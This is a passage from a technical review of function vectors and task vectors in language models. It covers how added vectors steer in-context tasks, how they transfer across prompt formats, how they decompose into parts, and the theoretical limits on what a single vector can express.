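The rotation weakens with depth, as the cosine between $\theta$ and $Q_\ell\theta$ rises from layer to layer. For late vectors, the matrix mostly changes their length. Some of this is unavoidable, because a late vector has fewer layers left to rotate it. At the last layer none are left, so the matrix is the identity. Late vectors also projected to words related to the task in most of the models, but this isn't inevitable. In Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, vectors from both early and late layers gave many irrelevant Chinese tokens.

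Yang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the model's states during steered runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at layer 8 didn't improve the lens readings for several layers, while adding one at layer 24 improved them at once. The change from delayed to immediate improvement came between layers 18 and 20, which is also where the lens starts to show the labels when the model works from examples. So in this case a steered answer becomes readable before the last layer, at roughly the same depth as it does with examples. However, the answer is always one of two labels, and the vectors were trained to make those labels likely.

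### From two labels to a different answer for every query

Film reviews are easy for a linear account to explain. The reconstructed vector raises both "positive" and "negative", so the information that decides between them has to come from the review. The vector only needs to make the model answer with a label, and the same change in the final state could do this for every review.

Another result suggests that the trained vectors for such tasks mainly carry the labels and little of the ability to choose the right one. Yang and colleagues trained a vector to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the labels "true", "maybe" and "false", then tested it on six other tasks. It reached 46.21% on a dataset that asks nearly the same question with the labels "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the other five. Guessing between the two labels would also score about 46.21% on the first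 dataset.

A single matrix is not enough to explain capitals and antonyms. It makes the same change to the final state for every query, and no such change can do the circular tasks described above. Yet vectors trained in the same way do make models give antonyms, so the later layers must respond differently to the same vector depending on the query.

The antonym argument rules out an effect that is the same for all inputs, but the effect could still be proportional to the vector for each query. Either property can be called "linear". Because the Jacobian differs between queries, doubling a small vector could double its effect on each of them while raising the scores of different words. Todd and colleagues' claim that the vector triggers nonlinear computation is right in the sense that the response depends on the query. How nonlinear the response is for a single query remains open.

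It is also unclear whether extracted vectors go through the same rotation, because the fitted matrices come from trained vectors and noise around them. One could settle both points by fitting a matrix to extracted capital vectors on some countries and testing how well it predicts the change in the final state on others. If one matrix can't predict which capital gains the most, a separate Jacobian for each country might do so.

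### Word-vector arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues studied a later process that is easier to read. They call it word2vec-style vector arithmetic, after a 2013 method for representing words as vectors. In word2vec, the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is roughly the same as the step from "China" to "Beijing", so adding that step to another country's vector gives roughly the vector for its capital.

The main example from Merullo and colleagues is GPT-2 Medium answering questions about capitals after seeing an example. When the state at the last position is read through the logit lens, the top token is first the country, such as "Poland", and in a later layer changes to "Warsaw". They describe this as forming an argument and then applying a function to it, and found that the output of an MLP often makes the change. They added that output to the state in an unrelated text, where the model was about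 to repeat the word "China", and the model output "Beijing" instead. The vector came from a question about Poland, so if it had simply contained the answer, the model would have output "Warsaw".

They found similar updates for past tenses and for capitalising words, and studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. The method didn't work on every query or equally well in every model.

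A fixed offset can change the output from a country to its capital only if the state already ranks that capital above the others. Suppose the state for Poland gives "Poland" a score of 10, "Warsaw" 7 and "Beijing" 2, and the offset raises every capital by 5. "Warsaw" then has the highest score at 12, ahead of "Poland" at 10 and "Beijing" at 7.

The evidence covers one-to-one relations, but being one-to-one isn't sufficient. Antonyms are roughly one-to-one too, but their queries and answers are the same kind of word, so an offset that raises the scores of the answers also raises those of the queries. Capitals are suitable because the queries and answers are different kinds of word. Merullo and colleagues also found that the mechanism applies when the model has to recall something from training, not when it can copy the answer from the prompt, so a task such as picking the first item of a list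 would have to work in some other way.

Todd and colleagues stress that Merullo's offsets behave in the opposite way to their function vectors. The offsets work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones. Both could still be parts of the same process, in which a function vector in an early layer leads a later MLP to write an offset. The offset would then be readable through the unembedding even though the function vector wasn't. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, a later article from the group behind function vectors, suggests that Merullo's offsets may be the same as the difference between "Athens" and "Greece" in the part of the state that represents meaning. Nobody seems to have added a function vector in an early layer and checked whether the late MLPs then write the offset.

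### What examples change in the states

If the model's state already favours the right answer, an added vector only has to put that preference into a form the unembedding can read. Several members of the group that trained task vectors had found evidence of this in May 2025, in ordinary runs with examples. Their paper, *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), gives two conditions for classifying a text correctly. The states for different labels must be separable by a flat boundary. They must also be aligned with the unembedding, so that they differ along the direction between the two labels' unembedding rows and the labels score higher than all other tokens.

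Accuracy on two labels provably can't exceed the best separability of the final states, and equals it when the states are fully aligned. For example, if the final states for positive and negative reviews differ only in a coordinate that doesn't affect the unembedding's output, the states are perfectly separable, but the model can't give them different labels.

Separability was measured with a linear probe trained at each layer and tested on new texts, and alignment partly with the logit lens. Across six classification datasets, eight examples raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B by about 80 percentage points, but the probe did nearly as well without examples. The model's states already mostly separated the texts, and the examples made the model express the difference as a label. Separability rose in the early layers and levelled off, and alignment then rose sharply. On film reviews, the main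 directions in the states projected to irrelevant tokens at layer 20, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second token on the list.

With all attention heads in place, the model's accuracy was 80.57%. Removing the 10% of heads that behave most like induction heads lowered it to 2.50%, although the states remained about as separable as before. Because the tasks have so few labels, accuracy this low means the model had largely stopped giving labels at all. Removing heads that attend to the previous token reduced separability and lowered accuracy to 33.11%. Removing random heads left accuracy at 79.13%.

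These results suggest what a task vector might do in classification. Adding the outputs of the induction heads to zero-shot runs at layer 30 raised accuracy substantially. But the method needs a small set of labels that recur across texts, and it is less clear what separability would mean for a task like naming capitals, where nearly every query has a different answer. Function vectors also helped GPT-J a great deal on prompts with shuffled answers. Those prompts already show the labels and the format, so the vectors do more than supply these.

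### Choosing an answer and giving it

In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (October 2026), Ding, Shi and Zhang use a separate vector for each of the two jobs. They worked mainly with models that answer questions about images. For each task, they trained a readout vector and a context vector, which they added to the token embeddings before the first layer. They added the readout vector to the last token of the prompt and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:", and the context vector to most of the other tokens, including the question and the image.

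Ding and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using two. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss at token $t$, which shows how a small change to that token's embedding would affect the error. If a group $S$ of tokens shares one vector, and the total size of the change is limited to $\rho$, the largest possible reduction in the loss is, to first order,

$$\Gamma(S)=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{|S|}}\,\Big\lVert\sum_{t\in S} g_t\Big\rVert .$$

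The sum of the tokens' gradients is small compared with the number of tokens if many tokens barely affect the output, or if their gradients point in different directions. Both problems arose in Idefics2, an open vision-language model. On a flower-recognition task, the last token and the answer cue accounted for 76% of the gradient, but a vector shared by all tokens would have applied less than 2% of its change to them. The best directions for the two groups were also nearly perpendicular.

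Ding and colleagues conclude that the readout vector sets the answer's format, while the context vector adds evidence about the particular query. The context vector can therefore help the model choose better among possible answers, but the model also needs the readout vector to turn that choice into an answer. The researchers say the two vectors together mainly bring out answers the model already has. On a set of general questions about images, LLaVA-Interleave-7B scored 27.65% with no examples, 68.61% with eight examples, and 76.07% with the two vectors. The method also outperformed 15 examples on Hendel's 18 text tasks.

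The context vector is the same for every query, but it can still add evidence about a particular query because the model combines it with the question and the image. Adding it to the question and image embeddings changes how later positions attend to them. A function vector added only at the last token can change what that position attends to, but it can't have the same effect because it leaves the other positions unchanged. Using more positions may matter less for text tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained separate vectors for the last five tokens of the prompt, average accuracy rose by only about three points, to 86.43%.

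## Whether each task has a single direction

Researchers often speak of "the antonym direction" or "the task direction", as if each task had exactly one. The phrase can stand for three different claims:

- A vector extracted from one form of prompt also works in another.
- Vectors extracted from different forms of prompt point the same way.
- Only one direction makes the model do the task.

If the vectors from two prompts point the same way, each should work on the other's prompts, because they differ only in length. But a vector can work on both sets of prompts even if the two vectors point in very different directions. If two vectors both work but point in different directions, the task has more than one working direction.

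The usual way to compare directions is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.2 is far more than chance would produce.

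Two vectors can have a low cosine and still share a component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part for the prompt's format, with length 3, and a perpendicular part for the task, with length 1. Two vectors with the same format but unrelated tasks have a cosine of 0.9, while two with the same task but unrelated formats have a cosine of only 0.1. The second cosine is low even though the task parts are identical, because the format parts are longer.

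### Between wordings of one question

In the study of steering and reading, Nadaf also tested whether a vector taken from one wording of a task works on prompts that use another. Each task has eight wordings, which give 56 ordered pairs, or 4,032 pairs over the 12 tasks and six models.

On tasks where steering worked at all, changing the wording lowered accuracy only slightly, by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points depending on the model. In base Llama, the largest drop was for Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on plurals rose from 85% to 89%, so at least one vector must have worked better on other wordings than on its own wording.

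The wordings come in four styles: ordinary sentences, code-like notation, questions and formal statements. If the vectors depended on style, they should work better within a style than across styles, but no model showed a significant difference. In base Llama, average accuracy was 42.4% within styles and 43.8% across them. Nadaf's statistics imply a standard error of about four points for that difference, so the test could miss a real effect of several points.

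Some wordings did much worse than others even when the vector and the test prompts matched. In base Llama, the weakest wordings for antonyms, country capitals, plurals and capital letters all begin with the query. "France's capital city is" reached 22%, while "The capital of France is" reached 86%. Both count as ordinary sentences, so comparing styles doesn't show this difference.

Nadaf also checked whether vectors with a higher cosine transfer better. The task alone explains between 40% and 59% of the variance in transfer accuracy, depending on the model, and adding the cosine raises that share by at most 1.1 percentage points. So once the task is known, cosine is generally a poor guide to whether a vector will transfer. It may still be useful for some tasks, because this analysis assumes that cosine has the same effect in all of them. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the correlation between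 cosine and transfer was 0.59 for colours but −0.12 for first letters.

It is harder to tell how alike the eight vectors for a task are. Nadaf used principal component analysis to find the direction that accounts for the most variance among them. Averaged over the models, its share of the variance was 72% for antonyms, 48% for capitals and 42% for colours. Nadaf treats a high share as a sign that the wordings share a direction. But the standard analysis first subtracts the average vector, which would remove what the wordings have in common. If Nadaf skipped that step, and all eight vectors have the same length and every pair has the same cosine $c$, the share is $(1+7c)/8$. The 48% for capitals would then mean a cosine of about 0.41, so vectors that transfer well might be only moderately similar.

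### From open questions to multiple choice

All of Nadaf's wordings are open-ended English prompts that name the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared formats that differ much more. They gave two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms, plurals, and causes with their effects. The examples were open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, or multiple-choice in English, where the answer is a letter, with 50 prompts per relation in each format. They ranked attention heads by causal effect, as in Todd's method, but averaged the effect over all three formats. They then summed the top heads' outputs to get one vector per prompt.

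For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Changing the language seems to matter less. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found that function vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by relation across two languages, while those from multiple-choice prompts all grouped together.

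The multiple-choice vectors still grouped together when Opiełka and colleagues asked for the chosen word instead of its letter, so the letters don't cause the grouping. When they used only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format, the multiple-choice outputs grouped by relation but were still nearly perpendicular to the open-ended outputs for the same relation.

The low cosine alone doesn't establish Opiełka and colleagues' conclusion that these heads contain no task representation that a linear method could find in every format. In the example with a format part and a task part, a probe could read the task from both vectors even though their cosine is only 0.1. Subtracting each format's average over the seven relations before comparing the vectors would show whether a common part remains.

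Their own patching results suggest that one does. They averaged a head's output over multiple-choice prompts, then substituted that average for the same head's output on open-ended English prompts with scrambled examples. For the best head, this raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. Part of the gain may come from removing the scrambled examples' effect on the head's output, but the multiple-choice output probably also contained something that the model could use in an open-ended prompt. When they patched from open-ended English to multiple choice, the largest effect was only 0.02.

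### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not on the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then made a second table, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two:

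$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j})=\rho\big(S_{\ell j},\,C\big),$$

where $S_{\ell j}$ contains the cosines and $C$ the ones and zeros. A head scores high if, for example, its output on a French antonym prompt is more like its output on a multiple-choice antonym prompt than on a French prompt about plurals. Adding up the outputs of the top-scoring heads gives what the researchers call a concept vector.

Concept vectors group by relation across formats, partly because of how the researchers chose the heads. Format still has some effect, since vectors from the same type of question have an average cosine of 0.55. In all four models, the top five heads for concept vectors share no heads with the top five for function vectors. But the top 100 of each kind in Llama 3.1 8B have 28 heads in common, compared with about ten if the heads were chosen at random.

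To compare steering, Opiełka and colleagues mixed three examples of one relation with two examples of English-to-French translation. Without a vector, the models tended to translate the next word. The researchers then added a vector for the first relation. In one antonym prompt with the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most, in percentage points.

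| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The French function vector therefore encoded both the antonym relation and the language.

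Across many prompts, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but often lost that effect when the formats differed. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. With concept vectors, the prompt also seems to determine the output language. When the researchers added English concept vectors to prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translation, the model's output shifted towards the Spanish antonym.

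However, concept vectors have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a task already in the prompt but can't start one, so the vectors that represent the relation most consistently fail the basic test of a function vector.

### How far the two studies disagree

Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on the style of the prompt, while Opiełka and colleagues find that a large part of what they encode is the prompt's format. The measurements conflict less than these conclusions do. Nadaf mainly shows that a vector taken from one wording works on others, which can happen even if the vectors for different wordings point in different directions. Nadaf's prompt formats are also much more alike than those Opiełka and colleagues compare.

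The extraction methods also differ. Nadaf subtracts the zero-shot average, which should remove much of what is specific to a prompt's wording. Opiełka and colleagues subtract nothing, so their vectors still reflect the prompt's layout, which may account for some of the near-perpendicularity.

Nadaf's conclusion about style therefore applies at most to open-ended English prompts. Even on those prompts, the vector may only make the model answer directly. One could test this by adding the vector for plurals to prompts about capitals. If accuracy on capitals also rose, the vectors would be transferring something other than the task. To compare the two studies properly, one would extract differences of means from multiple-choice and French prompts and add them to open-ended English prompts in the same model.

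### Instructions and examples

A prompt can specify a task with an instruction instead of examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended Todd's method to instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals". On about 50 tasks, they compared the resulting vectors with those from examples, mainly in Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. In the best models, instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

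Each vector is the sum of the outputs of 20 heads. The instruction and example vectors share seven heads in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. This overlap is small, but in the 8B models it is about ten times the 0.4 heads that two random sets of 20 would share on average.

Davidson and colleagues then took the heads they had found with one kind of prompt, either examples or instructions, and used those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Accuracy fell in both cases, but it usually fell less with instruction heads and outputs from examples than with example heads and outputs from instructions. They take this to mean that instructions rely on heads that also play a minor part when the model works from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

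Adding both vectors at once worked better than adding either alone, except in the base 8B model. Part of the benefit comes from stronger steering, since adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models and tests. The two vectors might also carry different information.

Instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models also steered several of the corresponding base models, in some cases nearly as well as they steered the tuned models. Vectors extracted from the base models' own runs on instructions were less effective. A model can therefore respond to a direction that it doesn't readily produce itself.

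Davidson and colleagues, who chose heads by their effect on the answer, conclude that function vectors don't reveal a common representation for instructions and examples, though they note that this can't prove there is none. Yang and colleagues instead chose heads whose outputs decode to words for the task, and these lexical task heads are mostly the same for both kinds of prompt. So the heads that most affect the answer can differ between prompts even while other heads represent the task in the same way.

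### Splitting one vector into parts

Even a vector from a single format may do several jobs. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, a paper from October 2026, split vectors for text classification into three parts. They start from a distinction between task recognition, such as knowing that the answer must be "positive" or "negative", and task learning, which means knowing which label belongs to which text. If $w_1,\dots,w_K$ are the unembedding rows for the labels, they define the directions

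$$d_{\text{rec}}=\sum_k w_k,\qquad d_{\text{learn}}(y)=w_y-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne y}w_k .$$

The recognition direction should raise the scores of all the labels. The learning direction should raise label $y$ above the others. Horiba and colleagues take a difference of means between prompts with and without task information, project it onto these directions and call the remainder the residual:

$$v=v_{\text{rec}}+v_{\text{learn}}+r .$$

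Any vector can be split this way, so the evidence comes from adding the parts separately, not from the decomposition itself. On two tasks with two labels each, adding $v_{\text{rec}}$ changed the model's preference for the labels over all other tokens but hardly affected its choice between them. Adding $v_{\text{learn}}$ changed both the preference and the choice. Adding more of $v_{\text{rec}}$ didn't always make the labels more likely.

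$v_{\text{learn}}$ can do less than the name "learning" suggests. With two labels, it points from one label to the other, so it favours the same label every time unless later layers respond differently to different texts. Always favouring one label can correct a bias, but it can't sort the texts. With more labels, Horiba and colleagues average the learning part over many texts. The directions $d_{\text{learn}}(y)$ add up to zero over all the labels, so much of this part may cancel on a balanced set of texts.

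They then changed the amounts of the two parts, using

$$u=\alpha v_{\text{rec}}+\beta v_{\text{learn}}+r .$$

They tried 42 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 2, where 0 removes a part and 2 doubles it, and rescaled each vector to the length of the model's state. They tested the best combination on 500 new texts per task. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Instruction vector | Adjusted | Example vector | Adjusted |
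|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.4% | 84.2% | 69.8% | 85.0% |
| Subjective or objective | 55.2% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 64.4% |
| Financial news | 45.2% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| News topics | 14.8% | 65.8% | 57.6% | 67.6% |

The gains partly reflect the choice of layer. Horiba and colleagues chose the layer where the adjusted vector did best and also tested the original vector there, which may have worked better at another layer. Both results for film reviews come from the last layer, so no later layer could process the text. Most positive reviews must already have been distinguishable from negative ones in the hidden state, and the vector only had to make the model output the labels.

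For two tasks in Llama 3.2 1B, Horiba and colleagues also estimated accuracy over the whole range of amounts. The best instruction vectors had a large recognition part and a small learning part. The researchers suggest that if the right label already ranks above the other labels, the vector mainly needs to raise it above unrelated words. The adjustment doesn't always help. On a task about implied commitments and refusals in Japanese financial replies, it improved the 1B model in later layers but did little or nothing for the 8B model.

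Splitting the vectors along random directions and adjusting those components sometimes helped too, though clearly less for instruction vectors. This is weak evidence that many directions work. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the vector's length, so adjusting it barely changes the vector. Some of the gain may come from picking the best of 42 settings.

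### Many vectors, possibly one switch

More than one direction can induce a task, but this is partly trivial. Accuracy depends only on which token ranks first, so tilting a working vector slightly will usually leave the answers unchanged. The interesting question is how different the working vectors can be.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that they can be very different. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the state to the logits. If $Jv_0=0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

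$$J(v+v_0)=Jv,$$

so adding $v_0$ to a steering vector has no effect on the output, to first order. But the Jacobian differs between prompts, and the same $v_0$ would have to satisfy this condition for all of them.

Their experiments cover five traits, including formality and politeness, rather than tasks. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector had little effect on most of the trait scores. However, random directions as long as the steering vector changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, so the trait scores are insensitive to many changes in the output. The modified vector also still contains the original one.

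There is more direct evidence that a single task can have several directions. Different ways of choosing heads produce different vectors that work for the same task, and vectors derived from instructions differ from those derived from examples. Nadaf also cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

This variety doesn't rule out a linear account. Suppose the later layers switch the task on whenever

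$$g\cdot v>0.9,\qquad g=(1,1).$$

The model measures the task along a single direction $g$, but many vectors have a large enough component along $g$ to work. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both work, although they are perpendicular.

If there is only one such switch, the average of any two working vectors must also work, because its component along $g$ lies between theirs. If instructions and examples have separate switches, the average might fail, because it contains each vector at only half strength. Davidson and colleagues added the two vectors at full strength, which could work in either case. Testing the average would better distinguish the two possibilities, especially with vectors that are barely strong enough to work.

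"The task direction" could therefore mean the direction $g$ that the model measures, if there is one, or a particular vector that steers the task. A function vector is only one of the vectors that can steer a task, and it depends on the model, the layer, the format and the extraction method. If its projection is unreadable, another vector for the same task may still be readable, as the outputs of the lexical task heads are. The model might also still be able to do the task after a function vector is removed from its states, because it may represent the task along other directions.

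## Tasks that one added vector cannot carry

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used tasks such as flipping the case of a letter to look for a limit on what one vector can express. After ten examples such as "a → A, B → b, c → C", Llama-7B flips the case of a new letter correctly every time. A task vector for flipping case gets only 55% right, although separate vectors for making letters upper case and lower case get 91% and 99% right.

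### A vector that works like one example

Dong and colleagues propose that an inserted task vector works like a single example made from a weighted blend of the examples in the original prompt. They call this the linear combination conjecture. If it is right, it would explain some failures, because a single pair such as "a → A" can't show a model what to do with a capital letter.

They derive the conjecture for small transformers with a simplified form of attention. These models learn to solve linear regression problems from examples. Each prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = Wx_i$, where the matrix $W$ is new in every prompt, and an empty arrow token separates each $x_i$ from its $y_i$. Dong and colleagues show that in one kind of solution the first layer fills the arrow positions with blends of the examples (up to constant factors):

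$$\bar x=\sum_i\beta_i x_i,\qquad \bar y=\sum_i\beta_i y_i .$$

Later layers use the pair $(\bar x,\bar y)$ as one more example. Given only a new query and the state from an arrow, such a model did about as well as with one ordinary example.

The limit follows from how these models use examples. One attention layer estimates $W$ by adding up $y_i x_i^{\top}$ over the examples. With only the blended example, the estimate is

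$$\hat W=\bar y\,\bar x^{\top},\qquad \hat W x=\bar y\,(\bar x\cdot x).$$

A matrix of this form has rank one, so its output is a multiple of $\bar y$ for every query. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can't map both $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$, unless $y=x$ or $y=-x$.

Flipping the case of one letter shows what goes wrong. Write "a" as $(1,0)$ and "A" as $(0,1)$, and take the two examples a → A and A → a. If the model keeps them separate, its estimate is

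$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps the two letters as it should. If it blends them with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, then $\bar x=(\beta_1,\beta_2)$ and $\bar y=(\beta_2,\beta_1)$, and the scores become:

| Query | Right answer | Score of "a" | Score of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | $\beta_1\beta_2$ | $\beta_1^2$ |
| A | a | $\beta_2^2$ | $\beta_1\beta_2$ |

With equal weights, both queries end in a tie. If both weights are positive and $\beta_1$ is larger, "A" scores higher on both queries. Either way, the model gets about half the answers right, close to Llama-7B's 55%.

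The same table also shows a gap in the argument. With weights of 1 and −1, "A" scores 1 and "a" scores −1 for the first query, and the scores are reversed for the second. Both answers are then correct, although the matrix still has rank one. The theorem requires the output to equal the right vector exactly, not just to rank the right token first. A language model may not be able to use this solution, because ordinary attention weights are never negative.

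A larger problem is that if every output is a multiple of $\bar y$, only two tokens can ever rank first, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones. A rank-one map therefore couldn't put 26 letters into upper case, or even copy them, yet task vectors in Llama-7B do both well. The letter's identity must reach the output by another route, perhaps through heads that copy from the query. The limit could still apply to the choice between upper and lower case. This would fit the errors Dong and colleagues describe, in which the model gives the right letter in the wrong case, but it is a looser claim than the one they prove.

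### Two-way tasks in Llama

Dong and colleagues built two-way tasks by mixing examples of a task with examples of its reverse. A prompt might contain "hello → bonjour" alongside a pair that goes from French to English. These are the results for Llama-7B with ten examples:

| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, reverse | Examples, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
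| English to French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English to Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Present to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present to past | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | | | 100% | 98% |
| Antonym | | | 83% | 73% |

Part of the drop occurs because the examples themselves work less well on most two-way tasks. With examples, Llama-7B translates correctly from English to French 83% of the time and from French to English 82% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the prompt mixes the two. Still, the vectors in the first seven rows keep only 51% to 67% of the accuracy that examples give on the two-way version, compared with at least 84% on each one-way version. Flipping case is the clearest failure because accuracy with examples is 100%.

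Dong and colleagues expected copying and antonyms to be the exceptions, since these tasks correspond to $y=x$ and $y=-x$. But their theorem covers a single pair of words. Hot and cold differ along one direction, and big and small presumably along another, so reversing both pairs needs a matrix of rank two. The theorem doesn't explain why the antonym vector works for a whole list of words. Perhaps the model already learned an operation for "give the opposite" in training, but not one for "translate this into whichever language it isn't in".

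The extraction method might also cause the 55%. With Hendel's recipe, if the dummy query is "D", the model may already have computed at the arrow that the answer should be lower case. The stored state would then contain "lower case" instead of "flip the case", which would give the right answer for half of the new queries. Training a vector directly on the case-flipping task would show whether the extraction is at fault.

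Some direct evidence suggests that vectors in large models are blends. At layer 12 of a language model, just before the layer where inserting the vector works best, the final arrow draws on the answers of all the examples. Changing a late example also alters the extracted vector more than changing an early one, as the theory predicts for models that process text from left to right. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a weighted sum of single-example vectors closely matches the vector for the whole prompt. None of this evidence shows that the later layers use the blend as they would use an example.

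If a task vector acts as one example, several vectors should help more than one. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-13B by taking prompts with four examples and replacing the states at all the arrows with task vectors. Accuracy on two-way tasks was 72.5%, slightly higher than the 70.4% they got by replacing only the last arrow, and 67.2% with no vector. If a vector does act as an example, it is a much better one than the model usually gets. In the same model, one vector with no examples beat one ordinary example in four of five groups of tasks, and by a wide margin for grammatical changes such as plurals (85.2% against 56.2%).

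### Adding vectors for different tasks

Some tasks have two steps, such as naming the capital of the last country in a list. For "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" the answer is "Paris". Todd and colleagues tried to build a vector for this task from three simpler ones:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}}=v_{\text{first, capital}}+v_{\text{last, copy}}-v_{\text{first, copy}} .$$

The sum should work if each vector consists of one part for choosing an item and another for what to do with it. The two "first" parts then cancel, as do the two "copy" parts, which leaves "last" and "capital". Anything all three vectors share, such as the layout of a list, appears once in the result.

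They compared the composed vector with a vector extracted from examples of the two-step task, and with giving the model ten examples in the prompt. They counted every question, including those that GPT-J gets wrong when given examples.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
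| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The composed vector does better than prompting with examples on three tasks. For capitals, the composed vector reaches 60% and the extracted one 15%, so a working vector exists that extraction did not find. GPT-J solves only 32% of these questions from examples, so prompts that demonstrate both steps at once may be a worse source for a vector than prompts for the simpler tasks.

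On other tasks the composed vector fails. GPT-J forms the plural of the last word 90% of the time with examples but only 29% of the time with the composed vector, and for French the composed vector does even worse than the extracted one. Part of the reason may be that the vectors being combined are weak. Among the six main tasks that Todd and colleagues tested on single words, the vectors for capitals and capitalisation steered best, and these two tasks also compose best. They suggest that composition works when a model selects a word and transforms it by separate mechanisms. That would fit the successes, but we can't tell from the results which tasks the model handles this way.

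### Finding a negation and finding what it negates

Most tests of function vectors use single words or short lists. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested them on whole sentences from online reviews. One task was to find the negation word, which was always "not", "no" or "n't". A harder task was to find the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope runs from "not" to "often".

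The test sentences combined words in ways that the examples did not. Yanaka and Yamamoto asked for the scope in several formats, and gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten examples each time:

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
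| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |

They then used only the sentences that a model got right when given examples, and tried both adding function vectors and overwriting states with task vectors. Accuracy at finding the negation word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Accuracy at finding the scope of the negation was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, format and method.

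The first result is less impressive than it sounds. Because of the filter, 90% in GPT-J means roughly 56% of all test sentences. There are also only three possible answers, and the right one appears in the sentence, so a vector that makes the model repeat a negation word would be enough to produce it.

Yanaka and Yamamoto offer two explanations for the poor results on scope. Answers of several words may be hard to induce, or the models may not form a clear representation of scope from the examples, in which case extraction can't recover one. Vectors also do poorly in the last-word format, which requires only a single word, so answer length can't be the whole problem. The second explanation seems more likely for GPT-J, which does worse than a simple baseline in two of the three formats even with examples.

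Overwriting the state generally worked better than adding a vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that overwriting removes the results of earlier computation, which adding a vector leaves in place.

### A subspace instead of a direction

A task might need several directions rather than one. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models represent a family of related tasks in a small subspace, meaning all the combinations of a limited set of directions. In its theory, which concerns linear regression, if the tasks in a family differ along only $r$ directions, the main error in learning one from examples depends on $r$ and hardly on the length of the full vector.

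Their main experiment used a large language model, Llama-3-8B, and 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. For each query they made one prompt with 12 consistent examples and another with corrupted ones. At layer 30 of 32 they then copied part of the last token's state from the first run into the second:

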